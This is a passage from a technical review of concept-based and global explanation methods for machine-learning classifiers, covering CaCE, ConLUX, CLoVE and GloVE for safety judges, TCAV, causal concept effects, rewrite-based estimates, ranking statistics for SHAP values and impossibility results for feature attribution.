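Explanations can be built from concepts from the start if someone first lists the concepts and can change each one in an input without changing much else. The explanation then gives a weight directly to "snow" or "exciting plot". If every input uses the same list, the concepts are shared columns, like age and income in a table, and methods such as MAME can compare explanations column by column. For the three film reviews whose important words were "terrible", "awful" and "great", a column for "harsh verdict" would make the first two explanations identical.

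*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines what the weight of a concept $C$ should measure:

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C=0)]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the concept to present or absent, rather than collecting inputs that already have it or lack it. Suppose wolves appear in 90% of snowy photographs and 10% of the others, and a perfect classifier outputs 1 for every wolf and 0 for every husky. Its average output is 0.9 with snow and 0.1 without, although it does not use the snow. Adding or removing snow would not change its output for any photograph, so the causal effect of snow is 0.

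The hard part is making the change. Deleting a word is easy, but "exciting plot" has no particular place in a review.

### ConLUX: LIME with concepts as components

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Attribution*, leave this job to generative models. Their framework, first called ConLUX and later renamed UnCLE, works with LIME, Kernel SHAP, Anchors and LORE. It changes two steps and keeps the rest of each method:

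1. A model proposes concepts for the input. For film reviews, a language model proposes properties such as a captivating plot or believable characters. For photographs, Segment Anything outlines objects.
2. Each entry of a mask now refers to a concept. A generative model produces an input that has the concepts marked 1 and lacks those marked 0. DeepSeek-V3 writes the sentences, and an image generator paints over removed objects with background.

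The black box then labels these inputs, and LIME fits its linear model as usual.

To test the rewriting, Liu and colleagues took 250 sentences from each of four datasets and requested ten altered versions of each. A second model judged that 95–98% of the versions met the requirements, as did 98% of altered photographs. This test doesn't detect unrequested changes. The prompt printed in the paper also has a slot for the concepts but none for the original sentence. If the software uses the prompt as printed, the new sentences can differ from the original in anything the list of concepts leaves out, so the explanation is only loosely about the original sentence.

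The reported gains are large. On average, concept-based anchors covered 11.2 percentage points more of the altered inputs, and their precision was 13.0 points higher. For one model of film reviews, coverage rose from 3.9% to 24.5%. Removing the most important components lowered the model's probability by about 0.16 more than in the original method for LIME, and about 0.15 more for Kernel SHAP. As with DSEG-LIME, some of this extra drop may be due to larger components.

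Eighteen graduate students predicted whether a classifier would give altered photographs the same label. Their "yes" answers were right 72% of the time after they saw a concept-based anchor and 64% after they saw scores from Explain Any Concept. Both explanations used whole objects, so the result favours the anchor's rules over scores but doesn't show whether concepts work better than superpixels.

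The rewriting has a cost. An explanation of a photograph took about 12 seconds, compared with 2 for ordinary LIME.

ConLUX proposes concepts separately for each input, so its explanations don't automatically share the same concepts. Its image regions are as hard to match across photographs as those of Explain Any Concept. For text, one could fix a single list of concepts for the whole dataset, so that the weights in every explanation would refer to the same concepts.

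### CLoVE and GloVE: rules for a language model used as a judge

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) do combine concepts from many inputs. They explain language models that judge text, here Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, which label prompts as harmful or harmless.

Their first method, CLoVE, explains single decisions. One judge wrongly labelled a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. CLoVE explains this in three steps:

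1. A separate language model argues for each label and condenses its arguments into concepts. Here it proposed "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" for "harmful", and "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry" for "harmless".
2. LIME finds the words that moved the judge towards each label, which were "cut off" on one side and "fish" and "cooking" on the other.
3. Another language model discards any concept that these words don't support.

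The result is a contrastive rule: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry. The DESPITE clause is useful to a developer because it gives the exception the judge should have made.

Gajcin and colleagues describe such concepts as sufficient to flip the decision, but CLoVE only checks that a concept fits the words LIME identified. It never changes the concept and reruns the judge to see whether the decision flips. For example, "distressing imagery" fits "cut off", but the judge may react to that phrase alone and label "remove the heads" harmless.

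The second method, GloVE, turns the rules into a graph. Each point is a concept, grouped by the label it supports, and a link joins two concepts that appeared on opposite sides of the same rule. GloVE then merges concepts over several rounds. In each round, it takes a cluster of similar concepts that support the same label, and a language model suggests names for the cluster. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each name. GloVE picks the name that the most concepts imply and merges those concepts into one, which keeps all their links.

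Merging can overgeneralise, as joining rules can in GLocalX. For example, two invented rules might be "weapon request DESPITE video game" and "poison request DESPITE chemistry homework". If the requests merge into "dangerous request", the new rule also covers poison in a video game, which neither explanation was about. FactReasoner can't detect this because it checks whether the name fits the concepts, not how the judge behaves.

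GELPE, the method that Gajcin and colleagues used for comparison, builds a decision tree from locally important words. The table gives the share of the judge's decisions that each summary reproduced on seven datasets:

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
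| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GloVE does better than the word-based tree for Granite Guardian, but for LlamaGuard the word-based tree scores higher on five datasets. The highest scores also mean little, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, and a rule that always answers "harmful" would agree with a competent judge almost every time. On the mixed datasets, GloVE reproduced 57% to 84% of the judge's decisions, while always giving the judge's more common label would reproduce at least half.

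The FactReasoner step mostly helps. Without it, the summary reproduced fewer decisions in nine of the 14 combinations of judge and dataset, and more in three. For LlamaGuard on SafeRLHF, the share of decisions reproduced fell from 0.77 to 0.32.

Another test counts against GloVE, although Gajcin and colleagues present it as evidence of robustness. When they pasted unrelated text around the prompts in OpenAIMod, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. If the rules described Granite Guardian faithfully, their accuracy would have fallen too.

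The rules did little to help people either. Eighteen participants used one of the two summaries to predict the judge's decisions on ten prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, compared with 50% for guessing.

### TCAV: concepts defined by examples

Some concepts are easier to show than to describe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by a set of example inputs, such as 30 pictures from a search engine. ACE uses their method, TCAV, to score its clusters.

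TCAV passes the examples and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary, $v_C$, as the concept. The sensitivity of a class to the concept for input $x$ is

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\bigl(a(x)\bigr) \cdot v_C,$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, up to the score for the class. With two activations, a gradient of $(2, -1)$ and a concept direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$ give $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so moving towards the concept would strengthen the prediction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S_C$ is positive.

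Even a random set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and drop the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result for "dotted" in zebras and kept "striped".

They also tested TCAV on a task where they could estimate the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" on pictures of cabs, zebras and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the caption. TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this accuracy. When fifty people used saliency maps to judge whether the caption or the image mattered more to a network, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

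A TCAV score for a whole class can convey information that a set of saliency maps does not. But TCAV needs activations and gradients, so unlike LIME it can't explain a black box. It doesn't need a model to rewrite the picture, though, because it changes the activations instead.

A concept defined by examples also picks up whatever else those examples share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs wear suits.

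### Changing one concept when others go with it

Age and grey hair go together, so making a face older could mean changing only the age or also letting the hair turn grey. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, argue that choosing between these requires a causal model of the concepts. Their model has arrows from age to grey hair and to glasses. They combine it with an image generator that redraws a face to match a list of concepts.

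Their score is the probability that changing a concept is enough to change the prediction. Let $z$ be a possible set of values for the concepts that depend on the changed one, and let $x_z$ be the redrawn picture. Then

$$PS = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{the change and the original picture}) \; \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,y(x_z) = \text{the other label}\,\bigr].$$

The generator produced four older versions of a woman whom a classifier had classified as young. The classifier still classified the version with neither grey hair nor glasses as young, but classified the other three as old. The score is 0.121, the probability of grey hair, glasses or both under the causal model. If age, hair and glasses were independent, only the version with neither grey hair nor glasses would count, and the score would be 0.

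Both numbers are correct, but the first covers everything that follows from being older, while the second covers what remains when hair and glasses stay the same. Bjøru and colleagues prefer the first because the second depends on which concepts are in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary also included wrinkles and every other visible sign of age, changing age while holding them all fixed would leave the picture unchanged. Their argument is sound for predicting what the model would do in a different situation, but the isolated change is usually more informative for finding shortcuts, because an inspector wants to know whether the snow itself affects the prediction.

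The causal model determines what to hold fixed when a concept is changed. We hold fixed the confounders, which are concepts that influence both the changed concept and something else in the input, and let the mediators, the concepts through which the change acts, vary. If the changed concept is snow, the season is a confounder because it affects both the snow and the animal's coat, while light reflected from the ground is a mediator.

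Correlated concepts can also distort TCAV. For a classifier that labelled faces "attractive", arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV score, 0.995 for women. When Bjøru and colleagues changed only the eyebrows of young women whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, the label changed for 3.4% of them. They suggest that TCAV's direction for eyebrows includes other features that tend to accompany them. But TCAV counts any small push towards a label, while their test counts only changes of label, so the contrast suggests but doesn't prove that correlated features distorted the TCAV score.

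The causal model is a weak point. In this demonstration, a language model set the direction of some causal arrows. The generator also drew grey hair poorly, which may have affected the classifier's outputs.

### Rewrites that change too much

A language model asked to change one concept in a text may also correct its spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found this in *RATE* while studying reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. When they asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of a text and change nothing else, it nearly always fixed the typos too.

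Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 for clean spelling:

| Text | Sentiment | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | negative | yes | 0 |
| Rewrite | positive | no | 3 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | negative | no | 1 |

Comparing the rewrite with the original gives an effect of 3. Comparing it with the second rewrite gives the correct effect, 2, because both texts now have clean spelling.

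Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two conditions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the concept's. The first condition fails if, for example, the rewriter makes reviews longer when it makes them negative but not when it makes them positive. The second fails if typos lower the reward more in a positive review than in a negative one.

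A test with known answers suggests that rewriting is less reliable than it looks. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write medical posts, personal statements and workplace interviews from explicit lists of concepts. They could then change one concept, update those that depended on it and have GPT-4o write the text again. This gave them reference values for the effect of each change on five models, which they compared with the estimates of several explanation methods. They also measured how often each method put the effects of two changes in the right order.

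Language-model rewrites succeeded 49% of the time, about chance level. The best method succeeded 74% of the time. It looks for an existing text that is similar but has the other value of the concept, instead of rewriting the original. Rewriting did better than matching on an earlier benchmark of short restaurant reviews, but people had written that benchmark's reference edits, and language models imitate human edits well. The new test may favor matching, since the texts available for matching came from the same generator as the reference texts.

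The errors can matter to an auditor. Work experience, education and race had the most influence on GPT-4o's assessments of job applicants. Instead of race, rewriting ranked socioeconomic status in the top three, and the best matching method ranked age in the top three.

### Concepts the model ignores, and concepts missing from the list

A language model can easily propose reasons that sound right but have no influence on the model it is explaining. One response is to let the explained model propose its own concepts. Another is to test every concept by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes.

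In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), the model being explained proposes concepts that separate its own predictions, marks them in each text, and rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time. A rewrite counts only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. If it fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts.

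This check is stricter than CLoVE's, but it only covers concepts on the list. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a strong headache that gets worse in the light. The rewrite removes the sensitivity to light and adds that the headache began that morning. If the list has no concept for when symptoms began, the check can't detect the addition. The same model also proposes, marks and rewrites the concepts, so it may repeat a misreading at every step.

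A model's explanations of its own decisions may also be unreliable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to edit a text just enough to change their own prediction. Larger models succeeded much more often, and the paper recommends testing such explanations instead of assuming they are right. This is easy to do by feeding the edited text back to the model and checking whether its prediction changes.

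Testing can remove a bad concept from the list but can't add a missing one. Some filters also remove useful concepts. When there are two classes, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues keep a concept only if it points to one class in more than half of the texts. This rule would remove a shortcut that appears in a fifth of them, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

The effect of a concept missing from the list can also be attributed to one that is on it. Bjøru and colleagues warn that a generator may learn two correlated concepts as one, under the name of whichever is on the list. If snow and pale ground always occurred together in its training pictures, and the list contained only "snow", the generator might remove both at once. The whole change in the classifier's output would then be attributed to snow. They suggest using sparse autoencoders, which find recurring patterns in a network's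 activations, to identify concepts that nobody thought to list. That option isn't available for a black box, because its activations can't be accessed.

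## How can a global summary be checked against the model?

One can test a global summary by removing the features it ranks highest, using it to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, planting a shortcut in the model to see whether the summary reveals it, or giving people a task that requires the summary. These tests measure different things, so a summary can pass one and fail another. None of them can recover differences between inputs that were lost when the local explanations were averaged.

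### What averages hide

Suppose feature A has a weight of +0.4 in half the cases and −0.4 in the rest, while feature B always has a weight of +0.2:

| | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.2 | B |
| Mean absolute value | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0 | A |

Neither mean shows that A works in opposite directions for different inputs. The standard deviation does show that A's effect varies, but not which inputs A affects in which direction.

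Summaries of Shapley values usually report the mean absolute value, as *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) does. The plain mean is best avoided because, if each explanation starts from the dataset's average output, the plain means of all the features add up to zero.

But the mean absolute value doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can score highly on it and have no overall direction. In their example, the output depends on the square of a feature, so the output is high when the feature is very low or very high, and the best-fitting straight line is flat. They report the slope and how well the linear summary reproduces the model's outputs beside the importance score. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports direction as a correlation,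 which would also be zero for a squared feature.

A wide spread of effects can suggest that there are subgroups to look for. In an example from *fmeffects* (2023), a software package for measuring these effects, the effect of a one-degree rise in temperature on a model's prediction was −20 at the lower quartile and +108 at the upper. Another option is to draw a curve for each input, but *RHALE* (2023) cautions that these curves have limitations when features are correlated.

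Grouping inputs by their Shapley values can mislead, because an input's values also reflect how the model treats other inputs. Suppose a model outputs column A when a switch is on and 0 when it is off. The switch is on half the time, independently of A, and A averages 0. For a row with A = 1 and the switch off, changing A has no effect, but A's Shapley value is still 0.25. *Regional Explanations* objects to such results. For each column, it instead trains a new model without that column, records how much worse the prediction for each row becomes, and groups rows with similar increases in error. This needs correct labels and new models, so it can't explain a fixed black box from its outputs alone. *GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for regions of the input space where different explanations agree.

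### Four rankings of the same explanations

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compared four ways of turning SHAP values into a ranking:

- the mean absolute value
- the range, from the lowest value to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of inputs for which the feature is among the three most important

They applied these to a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 and another that uses health records to predict the risk of death. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme cases. Capital gain had a much higher mean absolute value than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts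 both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range, so the white cell count mattered for more than a few unusual patients.

For the features in the table above, the range would be 0.8 for A and 0 for B. Ranking by range shows the variation in A but puts B last, even though B affects every prediction.

Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers, all of whom used the mean absolute ranking in their work. Seven returned for the main study, where they saw that ranking first and then all four. Five said they would investigate features whose rank differed between the lists. One traced capital gain's high average to outliers, and another found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggested missing or wrong data. As the researchers had hoped, participants became less certain that they understood the model, but they also worried about how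 long comparing rankings would take. They disagreed about which ranking suited which task.

Okeson and colleagues recommend comparing several rankings and choosing a statistic that suits the purpose, such as the range for finding outliers. This is sensible advice, but the interviews had no right answers, so participants may have become more cautious without becoming more accurate.

Okeson and colleagues also suggest applying Shapley values directly to a global quantity. SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey describe, does this by dividing the model's predictive performance, instead of its individual outputs, among the features. SAGE needs correct labels, and it may give little credit to a feature that changes many outputs without affecting accuracy.

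### Four kinds of test

| Test | What a good result can establish | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the top features | The model responds to those features | The altered inputs are unusual |
| Predicting new outputs | The summary matches the model on similar inputs | A correlated feature may predict equally well |
| Planting a shortcut | The method can find that kind of shortcut | Real shortcuts may be rarer or harder to name |
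| Giving people a task | Readers can use the summary | They may rely on what they already know |

AOPC-global is a **removal** test. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (Xenopoulos, Nonato and colleagues, 2022) notes that retraining the model on the altered data can avoid the problem of unusual inputs, but that tests a new model, as in the NormLIME experiment. Without retraining, the test can repeat the explanation's mistakes. If LIME's default filling hides the importance of smooth snow, a removal test with the same filling will hide it too. Removal can also miss a feature that has a substitute. If a classifier answers "wolf" when it finds either snow or pine trees, removing only the snow from a picture with both does not change the answer.

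A removal test also has to average its results, and it favours a ranking that averages in the same way. In the example above, removing A lowers the output by 0.4 in half the cases and raises it by 0.4 in the rest. The test favours B if it averages the drops, because A's drops and rises cancel out, but it favours A if it averages the size of the changes.

One way to check a global summary is to compare its predictions with the model's outputs on new inputs and score how often they match. Rules and linear models make predictions directly, but a ranking of features must first be turned into a rule or formula. The score needs a baseline, since always giving the model's most common answer can also score highly. Even a score well above the baseline can hide a rare shortcut. If a watermark decides 1% of the model's predictions, a summary that leaves it out can still match the model 99% of the time.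 The score also can't separate features that always occur together, such as snow and pale ground, unless the test includes inputs with only one of them.

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know what the explanation should find, as with the watermarks on zebras or the drums that always accompanied guitars. They first need to confirm that the model learned the shortcut, for example by comparing its accuracy on inputs with and without it. If the explanation method then finds the shortcut, that is evidence about the method, not about its summary of some other model. Researchers also tend to plant shortcuts that are easy to see and name, and they know what to look for.

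Asking people which explanation they prefer is a much weaker test than giving them a task. Participants in the NormLIME survey could have preferred a clear picture to an accurate one. Xenopoulos and colleagues cite surveys in which hundreds of non-technical users preferred LIME and explanations by example, but those preferences don't show that the explanations were accurate either.

A better test is to have people predict the model's answers and to include a group that sees no explanations, as Colin and colleagues did. If the summary doesn't help people predict, it may be wrong or just hard to use. Having a computer apply the same rules can help tell which. If the computer predicts well and people don't, the summary is probably too hard for people to use.

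### Comparing the shapes of explanations

Another approach is to check one set of explanations against another. This is difficult when the numbers are on different scales, as with LIME and SHAP. Xenopoulos and colleagues compare the shapes of the two sets instead, with a method called GALE:

1. It treats each explanation as a point whose coordinates are the feature weights.
2. It divides the inputs into overlapping groups by the model's predicted probability, and clusters the explanations within each group.
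3. It draws a graph with one node per cluster, and links clusters that share inputs.
4. It records the probabilities at which separate pieces and loops of the graph appear and disappear. To compare two graphs, it pairs up these records and takes the largest difference.

On seven real datasets, the distance between LIME and SHAP explanations was at most 0.01. On three of them, both were about 0.45 away from the explanations of an explainable boosting machine, a model that people can read directly. But LIME and SHAP were applied to a neural network, so part of that distance may reflect a difference between the two models.

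Agreement in shape is also weak evidence of accuracy. Swapping the labels "age" and "income" in every explanation would not change the distances between the points, so the graph would stay the same. GALE is more useful for checking settings. In an artificial dataset where four features mattered, the graph stopped changing once LIME was allowed to list at least four. So far, GALE handles only tabular data with two classes.

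### Limits in principle

Some kinds of explanation can fail even when they are computed carefully. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Exact Shapley values have both properties. LIME need not be complete, so the paper's theorem does not cover it.

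If a model has only one feature and its output is 0.8 for an input and 0.5 on average, completeness forces the feature's score to be 0.3. The score is the same whether the output is rising, falling or flat around that input, so a user can't tell from it whether to raise the feature.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Take any two ways a model might respond to a feature near an input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the scores. Then

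$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where the two terms are the rule's worst success rates on models of each kind. A coin toss also achieves 1. The proof needs a feature that varies continuously around the input, and baseline values outside that neighbourhood. It also needs a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks generally qualify, but linear models don't.

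This result concerns the worst case, and real networks could be easier to explain. But in tests on eight datasets, SHAP was usually close to random guessing in accuracy when used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. LIME did better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the tests treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about superpixels.

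The theorem does not rule out learning more from many explanations together. In the one-feature example, each score is the output minus the same constant, so the scores for many inputs would trace the model's whole curve. The curve cannot be recovered once the scores are reduced to one average.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and querying the model directly. For example, one can try random changes to find out whether a 5% change in some features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the features do, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect for one feature with five queries. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

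*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model's importance scores, stay the same after retraining, and rank every pair of features. Suppose a dataset lists income in both dollars and euros. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the dollar column, and another may produce one that relies mostly on the euro column. Any fixed order of the two columns is then wrong for one of the models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

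This is less of a problem for someone inspecting one fixed model, because that model can still have a faithful ranking. It matters when people treat the ranking as a fact about the data or keep using it after retraining. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of about 25 retrained models and reporting ties, but the result describes a family of models and may not describe the one in use.

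### Finding one set of features that suffices

A global probabilistic explanation avoids averaging weights. It is a small set of features $K$ that usually determines the model's answer across the whole input space. Its quality is its relevance,

$$R(K) = P\bigl(f(x) = f(z)\bigr),$$

where $f$ gives the predicted label, $x$ is a random input, and $z$ is another random input with the same values as $x$ for the features in $K$. The relevance is therefore itself a measure of how well the explanation fits the model.

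Take the "not bad" classifier, which gives a positive label only when both words are present, and suppose each word is present half the time:

| Words in $K$ | Global relevance | Local relevance for a text with only "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| "not" | 0.75 | 1 |
| "bad" | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Adding "bad" to the empty set lowers the local relevance but raises the global one. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that adding a feature never lowers global relevance. One can therefore start with all the features and drop them one at a time until no more can be dropped without taking the relevance below a chosen threshold, which leaves a set with no unnecessary features. On a fixed dataset this takes a manageable (polynomial) number of steps for any model, while finding such a set for a single prediction is NP-hard for neural networks.

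However, there can be exponentially many such sets. A feature's absence from one of them doesn't show that the model ignores it.

Koriche and Bounia fix the number of features and look for the most relevant set of that size. They code the two labels as +1 and −1 and write the model as a sum of terms, each involving a different combination of features. With $n$ and $b$ equal to +1 if "not" and "bad" are present and −1 if they are absent, the example becomes

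$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + n + b + nb).$$

The relevance of $K$ is $(1 + W_K)/2$, where $W_K$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in $K$, including the constant. For "not" alone, $W_K$ is 1/4 + 1/4, so the relevance is 0.75, as in the table.

The algorithm estimates the large coefficients by querying the model, discards features with little influence, and searches the rest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a set whose relevance is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for sets of at most $k$ features. The running time grows polynomially with the total number of features but steeply with $k$. The guarantee holds only when there are two classes and the features are independent and take a limited number of values.

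The method's main advantage is finding features that matter only in combination. In one artificial test, a single feature was informative on its own, while a group of others were informative only when all were known. In 28 of 30 runs with three or more features to find, a greedy search that adds one feature at a time stopped after finding the single feature, with a relevance of 0.75. The new algorithm found the full set in all 40 of its runs.

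On nine real datasets the advantage was much smaller. The new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211, but the greedy search's relevance was never more than 0.018 below the best. The greedy search also took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes to find five features on five of the datasets. The formal guarantee was weak in these tests because $\epsilon$ was 0.35 and relevance can only vary between 0.5 and 1 with two classes.

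For the COMPAS data on reoffending, the best set of three features was being over 31, having more than two prior offences, and being under 25, with a relevance of 0.86. The set does not show whether prior offences raise or lower the predicted risk. Because the method treats the columns as independent, the relevance figure also includes impossible cases in which a person is both over 31 and under 25.
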